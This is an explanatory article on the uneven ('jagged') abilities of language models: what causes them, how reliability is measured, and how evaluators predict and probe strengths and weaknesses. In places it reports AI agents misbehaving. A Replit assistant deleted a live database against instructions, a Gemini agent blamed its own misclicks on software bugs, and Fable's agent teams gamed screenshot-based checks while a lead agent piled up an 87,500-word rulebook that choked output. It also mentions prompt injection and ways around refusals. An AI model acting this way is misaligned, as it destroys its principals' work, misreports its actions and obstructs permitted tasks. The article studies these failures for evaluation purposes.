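# Mapping what language models do well and badly, and anticipating dangerous jumps in ability

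## What it means for a model's abilities to be uneven

A large language model is a computer program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use these models to write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best models of late 2026 match or beat specialists in parts of mathematics, programming and science, but they still make mistakes on questions that most people can answer in a minute. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test that Google researchers built from easy questions, gives an example of each. Language models have helped mathematicians make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, yet models from several companies miscount the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

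A model has a jagged profile when its strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's. The profile changes with every release, so a map of it goes out of date within months. Anyone who gives work to a model or has to judge what harm it could do needs a current map.

### How developers make a model and put it to work

Training starts with a vast collection of text and a neural network, which is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The network receives a passage with the next word hidden and gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that the true next word becomes more probable. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for general readers in The Yale Review, uses the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student "a lower grade than he". After enough training, the network should give "deserved" a high probability of coming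 next and "grapes" a very low one.

A network at this stage continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Human workers therefore compare its answers, and further training on their preferences teaches it to follow instructions. During 2025 the leading developers added another large stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results software can check quickly. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a program many times, the software marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) credits this stage with most of that year's progress and observes that abilities rise sharply on tasks similar to those used in it.

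A chatbot answers one message at a time, while an agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses again until the job is done. The software that supplies the tools, memory and loop is called the scaffold. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculators, search engines and code tools can change performance substantially. A claim about what a model can do is therefore incomplete without a description of the setup.

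### Ability, reliability and tendency

A model's capability boundary is the line between the tasks it can and cannot do in a given setup. Because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, two more terms, ceiling and floor, describe this variation. The ceiling is the best a model can do on a kind of task when it gets several tries. The floor is what it does correctly every time, across repeats and small changes of wording.

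Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 families of four closely related easy questions. For sixteen attempts at each family (four per question), they estimated how often at least one attempt succeeds and how often all sixteen do. The five best models score 100% on the first measure and average 85.8% on the second. Their ordinary score, the share of single attempts that succeed, is between 96% and 98%, which does not show that they fail at least once on about one family in seven.

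Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to assess four aspects of an agent's reliability: whether it behaves the same way on each run, whether it copes with small disturbances, whether its stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much damage a failure does. An agent that always fails on the same fifth of its tasks is easier to use than one that fails on a random fifth, because its owner can route those tasks elsewhere instead of checking everything. Across 15 models and 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy.

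Knowing what a model can do, and how reliably, isn't enough to predict what it tends to do when it has several options. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but The Yale Review essay notes that users can often get around the refusal with a cleverly worded prompt. In these cases, training changed the model's tendency without removing the ability. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a refusal alone whether the model is able to do the task.

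Single incidents are harder to classify. An AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues treat this as a failure of reliability and do not study models' values. Only repeated runs under the same conditions could show whether such an act is rare or common.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

People noticed this unevenness in computers before language models existed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to people even though they require a great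 deal of machinery. In his view, abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard mainly because people are not yet good at it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, says that how hard a task is for humans is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI, a milder claim than Moravec's. One of Erdil's examples is multiplying two ten-digit numbers in the head, which most people can't do but computers did in the 1950s. Another is outlining each cat in a photograph, which people find easy but software couldn't do as well until the 2010s.

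The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, but researchers discuss only the interesting ones. They ignore tasks that are easy for both humans and AI, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out those two groups creates an inverse relation between what is hard for humans and what is hard for AI through selection alone. Narayanan adds that computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem, improved abruptly around 2012, and that most of the ideas behind the breakthrough already existed when Moravec's book came out.

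The selection argument weakens Erdil's version too, since including tasks like tic-tac-toe and predicting the stock market would raise the correlation. This matters less than it seems for mapping a model's abilities, because the tasks worth testing are those whose outcome is in doubt, and how hard a person finds those tasks is a poor guide. The vision example is more useful as a warning that a seemingly fundamental weakness may disappear with faster hardware.

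The current vocabulary dates from September 2023, when *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues including the management scholar Ethan Mollick, described a boundary that runs unevenly through tasks that seem similarly difficult. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner explains the diagram that made the idea popular. A smooth dashed line joins tasks that seem equally hard to people. The boundary of what AI can do zigzags across that line, so some of these tasks fall well inside the boundary and others fall outside it.

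Karpathy arrived at the term "jagged intelligence" in a post of 25 July 2024, two days after showing a leading model give the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he had perhaps come across it before, according to *Phrase* (O'Toole 2026), a note on the term's origin for the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

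### The consultant experiment of 2023

That paper reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly split them into two groups that did different kinds of work. Everyone first did a task similar to their group's main one, without AI, to set a baseline. Within each group, the researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Participants had reason to try because their performance could affect their bonuses.

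The 385 people in the first arm developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks ranged from proposing ten ideas to segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Independent graders scored the quality of the work from 1 to 10. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the prompting guide, a gain of about 32% for the two AI groups together. Consultants who had done worse on the baseline task gained the most.

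The measured quality gain depends on the grader. Design students with footwear experience, who judged only the creativity of the first set of ideas, found a gain of 12% to 14%. Three of them later graded all 18 tasks and found a larger gain than the original graders had.

The 373 people in the second arm advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked sufficient alone, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when it received both along with the instructions.

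| Second arm: the brand recommendation | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time on the task | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Taking the two AI groups together, correct answers fell by 19 percentage points. The prompting guide seems to have reduced accuracy further, although the difference between the two AI groups is only weakly significant. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more convincing (bottom row), whether those recommendations were right or wrong, so the prose would not have helped a manager spot the errors.

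The fall was measured on a single task, which the researchers had adjusted in pretests until it was too hard for GPT-4. The experiment therefore measures how much worse skilled people do when they misjudge the limits of the model's abilities, but not how often ordinary work exceeds those limits. The researchers had registered their design and main analyses in advance, but not the idea of a jagged frontier.

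Newer models have replaced the GPT-4 of spring 2023, so the figures don't describe any tool a consultant would use today. The study's warning about misplaced trust has held up, as has its point that any given task may move inside the boundary when a new model appears. The examples of failure have kept changing. Toner recalls that the best models of 2024 answered about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions but could not say whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice. By 2025 an agent running on Google's Gemini could sell T-shirts online, but it attributed its own misplaced clicks to software bugs. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes Karpathy's complaint that Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model from Anthropic, can rework a 100,000-line program yet advises walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there.

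By November 2026, much of the trouble that models still had with easy questions was inconsistency. The best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got at least one answer right in every family of questions. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

### Uneven compared with people

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an inherently human-centred idea, because a task is difficult only relative to whoever attempts it. By their definition, a model that was better than people at everything by the same margin would be perfectly smooth, as would one that was uniformly worse. The choice of people also matters. Average adults are the natural comparison for everyday use, but expert programmers are the relevant one for judging whether a model could help break into computer networks. Morris and colleagues also propose a jaggedness index that condenses the comparison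 into one number.

People's abilities are uneven too. An excellent surgeon may be terrible at chess, which is why Morris and colleagues use averages over many people. People also make mistakes on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each family without tools, and 90.8% of the answers were right, even though the team had already removed every question that fewer than three of the four could solve. The best models score higher on single attempts. The people weren't given repeats or variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 85.8% floor.

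Uneven abilities cause practical trouble because they make it harder to infer one skill from another. Among people, one skill often predicts similar skills, as The Yale Review essay observes, and examinations and job interviews depend on this. An employer who watches a candidate solve a hard case can assume that the candidate will read a simple chart correctly. A model that solves the same case may still misread the chart, so somebody has to check its reading.

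### The order of the work

Checking for uneven abilities works best in a fixed order. Evaluators first use what they know about a model's training to predict where it will be strong and weak. They write the prediction down before testing the model, so that the results can prove it wrong. They then probe the model by hand, which is quick and reveals surprises that existing tests don't cover. Finally, they measure its abilities formally, repeating each test enough times to show the model's worst performance as well as its best.

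Those three steps describe the model's current abilities. The fourth is to ask what could close each important gap, whether more training, a better scaffold or gaining one missing skill. The evaluator uses the answers to pick a few domains to watch, where a sudden gain would change how much harm the model could do, and decides in advance what result would call for action.

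## Predicting strong and weak areas from how models are trained

Before running any test, an evaluator can estimate how well a model will do a task by asking how the model could have learned it. Some causes of uneven ability lie in the training, such as whether software can check the results and what the developer chose to include. Others lie in the task, which may require unwritten knowledge, sharp eyesight, resistance to attackers or physical presence.

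### Results that software can check

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at a task and a quick way to mark them. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), gives three conditions that a task must meet for a model to practise it. The task must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that something can score each one.

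Mathematics meets all three conditions when people write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026). This cutting is safe to automate because the checker rejects any version with a missing step.

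Toner gives the example of arranging a summer of camps for two or three children, a task that fails Karpathy's conditions. Some camps last a day and others a week or more, the reviews vary, and the children want to go where their friends are going. The planning isn't intellectually demanding, but nobody can rerun the summer, a family gets only one result a year, and no program can score it.

Long tasks are harder to practise even when software can check the final result. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps to reach a solution and learns nothing until that solution gets a score.

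The set of checkable tasks is growing. According to Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, AI and the proof assistant Lean now automate part of the work of proving programs correct, which has traditionally taken specialists. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), a transcript of a conference talk, Karpathy suggests that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, and that a panel of language models could judge even writing. Training against such a panel would also reward whatever the panel wrongly rates highly, so the resulting skill is likely to be less dependable than skill at proofs.

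### What developers choose to train on

For a model to become good at a checkable task, a developer also has to care about the task. Karpathy sums up the pattern of strengths as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", and illustrates the second part with chess. OpenAI's GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes this to someone at OpenAI adding a huge amount of chess data to the training text, though many people took it as a sign of general progress. Karpathy is recalling something read online, which is weaker evidence than a developer's own record. If the explanation is right, the model would have improved much less at a little-played board game with equally clear rules, whose games nobody had added to the training text.

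Many of these choices are commercial. Developers build many practice environments for programming because programming is valuable, and they leave out other checkable tasks that few customers would pay for. The work is also slow. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng writes that to improve a model in one niche of finance or healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. He says they may also build many simulated websites where a model can practise using a web browser.

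Outsiders rarely see the full list of training material, but they can look at what the developer sells and which test scores it advertises. Sutskever suspects that teams draw on well-known tests when they design new training environments, because they want good results on release day. Patel replied that, in that case, the researchers were the ones gaming the score. A high score on a famous programming test may therefore be a poor guide to how well the model does programming work that the test leaves out.

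### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

The effect of training data is easiest to see in a model that has learned only one task. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model from scratch on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

The model used the same type of neural network as ChatGPT but was not trained on any human language. Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols, with one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark a solved board. Every sentence starts with 16 symbols that describe the starting board, then lists the tiles to slide in order, and ends with the full stop. A conventional program, the "teacher", solved a million randomly shuffled boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions,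 which amounted to choosing the next move.

Bhatia then tested the model on 3,000 random boards that weren't in its training set. It reproduced the teacher's exact moves on 2,996 of them, solved two with different moves and failed on two. The model can't have done this by memorizing boards, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the training set covered about 0.00001% of them.

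The model failed on a board that was one move from completion. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move, which lost the game. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the correct response was to stop immediately. It had given its first wrong moves a probability above 97%, so its confidence did not indicate that they were wrong.

The cause is that Bhatia drew the training boards at random, and a random shuffle almost never leaves the tiles nearly in order. Most boards need at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million needs 20 or fewer. A million random boards would include about 0.3 such boards on average, so the model was almost certainly trained on very few, if any.

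The failure is narrower than it first appears, because the position was familiar and only its presentation was new. Each of the teacher's solutions passes through a nearly finished board just before its last move, so the model had predicted that move a million times. But it had almost always done so after a long run of earlier moves, rather than with the nearly finished board written out at the start.

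Bhatia points out that people, by contrast, can solve the easy boards if they can solve the hardest ones. The lesson for evaluators is to ask how often a kind of task is likely to appear in the training data, in the form users will present it, before asking how hard it looks.

Commercial models train on far more varied material, and they can use tools to get around a gap. In Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (2026), the solver has to cover 90 numbered hexagons, arranged around a central one, with a chain of paths that each add up to 20. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 found a valid solution without needing practice at the puzzle, because it wrote a C program to search for one. ChatGPT stopped without solving it, possibly because it ran out of time on a limited subscription.

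Researchers have not settled how far models can generalize beyond their training without such help. Brand (2026), in *Let's teach an LLM to play a game*, notes that most of the supposedly new tasks in published studies look similar enough to training data that a model could succeed by interpolating between examples it has seen. Brand thinks the question is even less clear for skills learned through reinforcement learning.

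### Context, eyesight, adversaries and presence

A model can use only the information that reaches it. Toner asks whether someone could paste everything a task requires into the context window, the material a model can take in at once. This is nearly possible for a program's source code, which is already text. A colleague of Toner's who manages a research centre's finances at Georgetown University has a job at the other extreme. The colleague works through several awkward web portals and has to know which guidance documents are out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers a call or an email. Much of this exists only in people's heads. Toner expects that a model adapted to Georgetown's system would have to start again at the next institution.

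Pictures are a separate difficulty. A model converts an image into a sequence of units, much as it does with text, and this can lose details that matter to a task. Ng says the conversion "still seems like a hack". August (2026), in *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, found in July that leading models could work for hours on security flaws but did terribly at jigsaws. The hexagon maze was easier in this respect because the prompt listed every number row by row, so Fable didn't need the picture.

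Claude planned to turn the jigsaw into a problem of the same kind. It proposed to trace the outline of each side of a piece, shift and rotate the outline into a standard position, and record about 100 points along it. A program would then reverse and flip one outline and measure its average distance from another to see whether the two sides fit. August explains that this turns fitting pieces together into algebra. A prediction of visual weakness should therefore specify whether the model may use code to measure the image. If it may not, errors in seeing the image are likely. Such errors accounted for most of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded.

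A model that works well enough for cooperative users may not be reliable enough when someone is trying to make it fail. Everyone in a laboratory wants a research model to succeed, but a customer-service agent on the open web also meets people who want it to fail. They can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. Toner says that models are getting somewhat harder to attack but that people who put in the time still succeed, and that military users face opponents with strong reasons to try. Attackers look for the inputs on which a model does worst, so its average score is a poor guide to how well it will withstand them.

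Physical work depends on experience that people seldom write down. Some materials research suits existing laboratory robots, which can mix powders or liquids and measure the result. Toner's husband, a chemist, instead builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite fit, works out why and builds another. A senior colleague could advise him by video call. That advice would count as a "cognitive" task under the usual definition, but it would draw on decades of handling equipment.

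Work that depends on relationships raises a similar problem. Models can already build rapport with one person through text, but Toner thinks they will take longer to learn to manage a video call among people with conflicting goals or to earn a supplier's trust over years. There is less evidence for this cause than for the others, since Toner argues from examples and reports no tests.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

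All these causes would matter less if a skill learned in one area carried over easily to related areas. Sutskever told Patel that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". A programming model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. Sutskever likens today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, and he and Patel both expected that student to have the better career.

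Patel thought developers could respond by adding practice environments that reward good judgment as well as contest answers, or by looking for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve in another. The difference matters for prediction because new environments would raise abilities more or less one at a time, whereas a better method could raise many together. Patel also asked whether reading the whole internet already gives models something like the first student's hours of practice in every subject. Sutskever answered that this stage of training has no real human counterpart. By the age of 15, a person has seen only a tiny fraction of that text and knows much less, but wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

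The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the essay in The Yale Review, suggests that the cause lies in how models encounter the world. People have bodies and desires, act to find things out, and care what happens next, whereas a language model learns by predicting text. Mitchell cites an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. Mitchell discusses the same theme in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview about why AI doesn't think or reason as people do.

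Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from text. In 2022, Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Ilya Sutskever argued in 2023 that to predict people's words accurately, a network has to learn about the world and about people's hopes and motives.

Mitchell's account fits the first stage of training better than the later ones, in which models take actions and receive feedback. The kiwi result is from 2025, so it describes older models. Her explanation gives a reason to expect strange failures but little help in predicting where they will occur, because a model lacks a body whether it is playing chess or planning a summer. Sutskever's remark is easier to apply, since it suggests that an evaluator can trust a model most on tasks that closely resemble its likely training and should trust it less as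 the resemblance fades.

### A checklist and three predictions

The table applies six questions based on these causes to three jobs: rewriting a billing program in another programming language, counting stock from photographs of shelves, and organising a conference for 200 people.

| Question | Rewriting the program | Counting the stock | Organising the conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software check the result? | Yes, if the old program has tests | Only against a count by hand | Very little of it |
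| Does the developer have reason to train on it? | Strong reason | Some | Some, for the office work |
| Does the context fit into text? | Nearly all of it | No, it is in the picture | Partly |
| Does it need fine visual perception? | No | Yes | Occasionally |
| Might somebody try to make the model fail? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, because strangers can email it |
| Does it need physical or social presence? | No | Somebody takes the photographs | Yes |

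A leading model should rewrite the program well and consistently in the parts that the tests cover. Its mistakes should be concentrated in requirements that nobody thought to test. Karpathy found one such mistake while building an app in which customers signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, though customers may use different addresses for Google and Stripe. Tests would miss this error if every test customer used the same address for both.

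On the stock count, the model should do well with a few separate items and badly with crowded shelves where boxes overlap. Its answers should vary between photographs of the same shelf. If it can run code that reads barcodes, its accuracy should rise sharply. If it were equally accurate on sparse and crowded shelves, that would refute the prediction and suggest that the developer has trained it for this kind of image.

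A model is likely to do some parts of organising a conference better than others. It will probably produce a good timetable, budget and set of invitations from written information. It will probably do worse at choosing between two venues that nobody has described in detail, and at keeping a supplier's goodwill when plans change. A carefully written email from an outsider will probably sometimes get it to do something the organisers don't want. A single score for "event planning" would hide these strengths and weaknesses, so the evaluator should predict and test each part separately.

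### Will the gaps close?

Toner proposed in October 2025 that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things. On this view, AI could still eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. The claim is about the years before then and the order in which abilities arrive. Toner compares this period to hot and cold fluids mixing. The temperature eventually evens out, but for a long time the fluid contains swirling patches that are very hot or very cold.

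One opposing view is that general scaling, meaning more computing power and data, will improve every ability. Toner's example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that places GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Sutskever, however, expects that making models 100 times larger would make a difference without transforming what they can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

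Another view is that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it can find and fix its own weaknesses. Toner allows that this view may be right. Mowshowitz wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also might not (*AI #195*, 2026).

AI may be slower to master research because research may depend on taste, which software can't easily check. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, doubts that this will hold AI back for long. Evolution presumably selected for scientific judgment in our ancestors, just as it selected for recognising faces, using language and understanding other minds. AI has been matching or surpassing people at those skills, so Coey sees no reason for science to be different. Coey adds that AI abilities could be extremely uneven, since an AI might reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 and still be worse than the best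 human at selling business software.

The disagreement is about what an automated researcher would need. To make a model better at planning summers, it would need to tell whether a new version plans better than the old one. Without a quick way to measure that, it faces the same obstacle as a human researcher, though it can try many more ideas. It could get around the obstacle by discovering the kind of training method Patel described, which carries skills from one area to another. Many gaps might then close quickly.

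In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning from its own experience. If they are right, no collection of practice environments will cover everything a model needs to learn.

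The events of 2026 partly support each side. Individual weaknesses have disappeared quickly. For example, models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", but Karpathy believes that developers have since patched this. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles built like small video games, rose steeply during the year. Models improved even faster at mathematics, but Toner's account would also predict sharp gains where software can check the answers.

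Other observations suggest that closing one gap doesn't close the rest. Coey wrote in May that the distance between models' best and worst performance was growing, but gave no measurements. In *AI #197* (December 2026), Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. That is one user's impression, but such a mixed result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability is a single quantity that rises with each release.

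On this evidence, weaknesses can disappear quickly, but nobody has yet shown that they disappear together. Ng expects rapid progress even if developers keep filling gaps one at a time. An evaluator should therefore record the cause of each predicted weakness. If a developer then releases a better way of reading images, the evaluator should retest the stock count but can keep the forecast about the supplier's goodwill.

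## Probing a model by hand

Once an evaluator has written down where a model should be strong and weak, the quickest check is to give it some work and examine the results closely. People who use models heavily do this every day and gradually learn what the models can and can't do. Mollick wrote in April 2025 that working out where AI succeeds and fails often takes human expertise (quoted in Willison 2025). But even people who know the subject remember striking successes and failures better than ordinary ones, and a written procedure helps to correct for this.

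### How to run the tests

Suppose an accountant wants to know how much of a small company's bookkeeping a model could take over. She starts by choosing ten or twenty tasks whose results she can judge herself. Work she finished last year is ideal, since she knows the right answers and nobody has published them. The set should include a few tasks that look easy for the model, a few that look hard, and many whose outcome she can't predict.

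Before running a task, she writes down what will count as success and how likely she thinks it is. She makes the standard specific enough that a draft can fail it, such as "a reminder that gives the right amount and that I would send without editing" rather than "a good payment reminder." She records the probability because people who have seen a result easily convince themselves that they expected it.

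She then runs each task several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. A model that succeeds 70% of the time will look competent in most single trials and will pass three in a row about a third of the time.

Next she changes things that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, the order of the invoices or the phrasing of the request. If the results change, the model's success depended on those details. She also changes the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Low effort is fast and cheap, but the model reasons less, so a failure there shows little about the best it can do.

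Checking the final answer isn't enough, because an agent can make a ledger balance either by finding the missing payment or by inventing an entry that fills the gap. The accountant therefore also reads the spreadsheet's formulas and the agent's record of its actions.

For each run, she records the date, the exact model, the effort setting, the tools, the prompt, her forecast, the outcome, and how any failure happened. When a new model comes out, she makes new forecasts and reruns the same tasks. She keeps some tasks that the old model passed, because a new release can be worse at some things.

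### Mollick's tests of Claude Fable 5.2

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes hard jobs that he gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch in November. Developers have concentrated on code and video, so he chose jobs from several other fields too. He wanted to know whether the model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and he concluded that it "almost" was.

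The first job was to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. The keyboard has a few keys that light up, a knob and a joystick, and Mollick could find no public instructions for converting it. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and worked out how to colour each key and read the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, including the memory game Simon and one in which the player cracks a safe by turning the knob. The games worked on the first try. The causes in the previous section predict success on this kind of task, since everything the model needed was in code.

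Mollick next asked for a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick teaches entrepreneurship and would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

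He stopped the experiment before launch because he worried the business would take customers' money without giving them enough in return. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about planning and very little about sales, where a model has to deal with people over months.

For the third job, Fable rebuilt a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. Mollick wanted it to be fun. The website covers the 35 major works on Auden's list and adds notes from his published scholarship. Some of Fable's agents criticised the text and others compared its claims with the sources. Mollick thinks the project would have taken people months. Neither he nor the other AI models he used to check it found a major error.

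The first version was accurate but dull, a fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick complained, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. Later he asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, and it wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poems. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but had not noticed any of them itself. Mollick found it hard to tell whether the model's taste or his instructions were to blame.

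The research task was to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship and do original work on it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), Mollick's first impression was that the paper exceeded what he expects of a second-year doctoral student. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the research interesting and useful. But the paper was 182 pages long. Fable had answered every criticism from its reviewing agents by adding another analysis and had cut nothing.

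The same habit caused more problems in a longer project, in which Fable directed teams of agents that built three-dimensional worlds out of code. They made 328 worlds in two days, but the quality was uneven, and three teams had separately built a whirlwind of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. Mollick told Fable to stop building and polish the worlds it had.

As a test of "polish", the agents required each new version of a world to beat the old one on 12 screenshots judged by AI reviewers. The teams soon learned to improve only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote a rulebook, then added a rule for each new problem. Within 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, and the number of new worlds had fallen from hundreds a day to about ten. Mollick had Fable set up a second team to act as outside consultants, and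 output rose to more than 30 a day.

As 凤凰网 points out, the projects had plenty of critics and checkers, but they all looked for faults and added repairs, and none checked whether the work had become too long, repetitive or dull. A tester who looked only for factual mistakes would have missed this weakness. Mollick accepts some of the blame because his instruction was vague.

These tests are good evidence of what Fable can do at its best. They are much weaker evidence of how badly it can do, because Mollick chose the jobs, gave expert feedback and reported one attempt at each. His verdicts also vary in strength, since he is an authority on business plans but had to rely partly on other models to check the scholarship on Auden. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on their own work,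 and none met the standard they set for an employee.

Few readers can repeat the larger experiments. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to run Fable for more than a few minutes at a time, and so had to assume Mollick's account was honest. Readers can run smaller tests. Mollick had also asked Fable for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers, and Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, adapted that prompt for a bioinformatics blog. In about 15 minutes, Fable made a working web page that encodes a sentence as DNA, breaks it into short fragments with errors, and tries to reassemble it. The run used about 5% of the weekly allowance on a $20-a-month plan.

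### Testers with other methods

For a couple of years, the programmer Simon Willison has asked new models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing has to be an SVG, an image made of written instructions for shapes and their positions, so the model can't paint it directly. He runs the prompt at every effort level and publishes the pictures side by side with their costs.

Because the task never changes, small differences are easy to see. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew a better pelican at its lowest effort, for just under ten cents, than the older GPT-5.6 Sol drew at any effort. Below maximum effort, however, Astra did not reliably put the bird's legs on both sides of the frame. Willison repeated the exercise in November, in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). At maximum effort, GPT-6.2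 Astra got the feet right, and the picture cost 89 cents, up from 63 for GPT-6 Astra. At the next effort level down, the price fell from 34 cents to 18.

Performance on a single task can stop predicting performance on others. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* that the models that drew good pelicans in 2025 also tended to be good at other work, but that by July 2026 this connection had weakened and he was losing faith in the test. The most useful comparisons now are between models in the same family and between effort levels of one model.

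Mowshowitz judges models mainly by using them for daily work, and finds Claude Opus 5.5 better at editing than the newer and generally stronger Fable 5.2. This method reveals qualities that fixed prompts don't test, such as whether a model's suggestions are worth reading. But it involves no forecasts or blind comparison, so a reader can't separate the model's merits from the user's habits.

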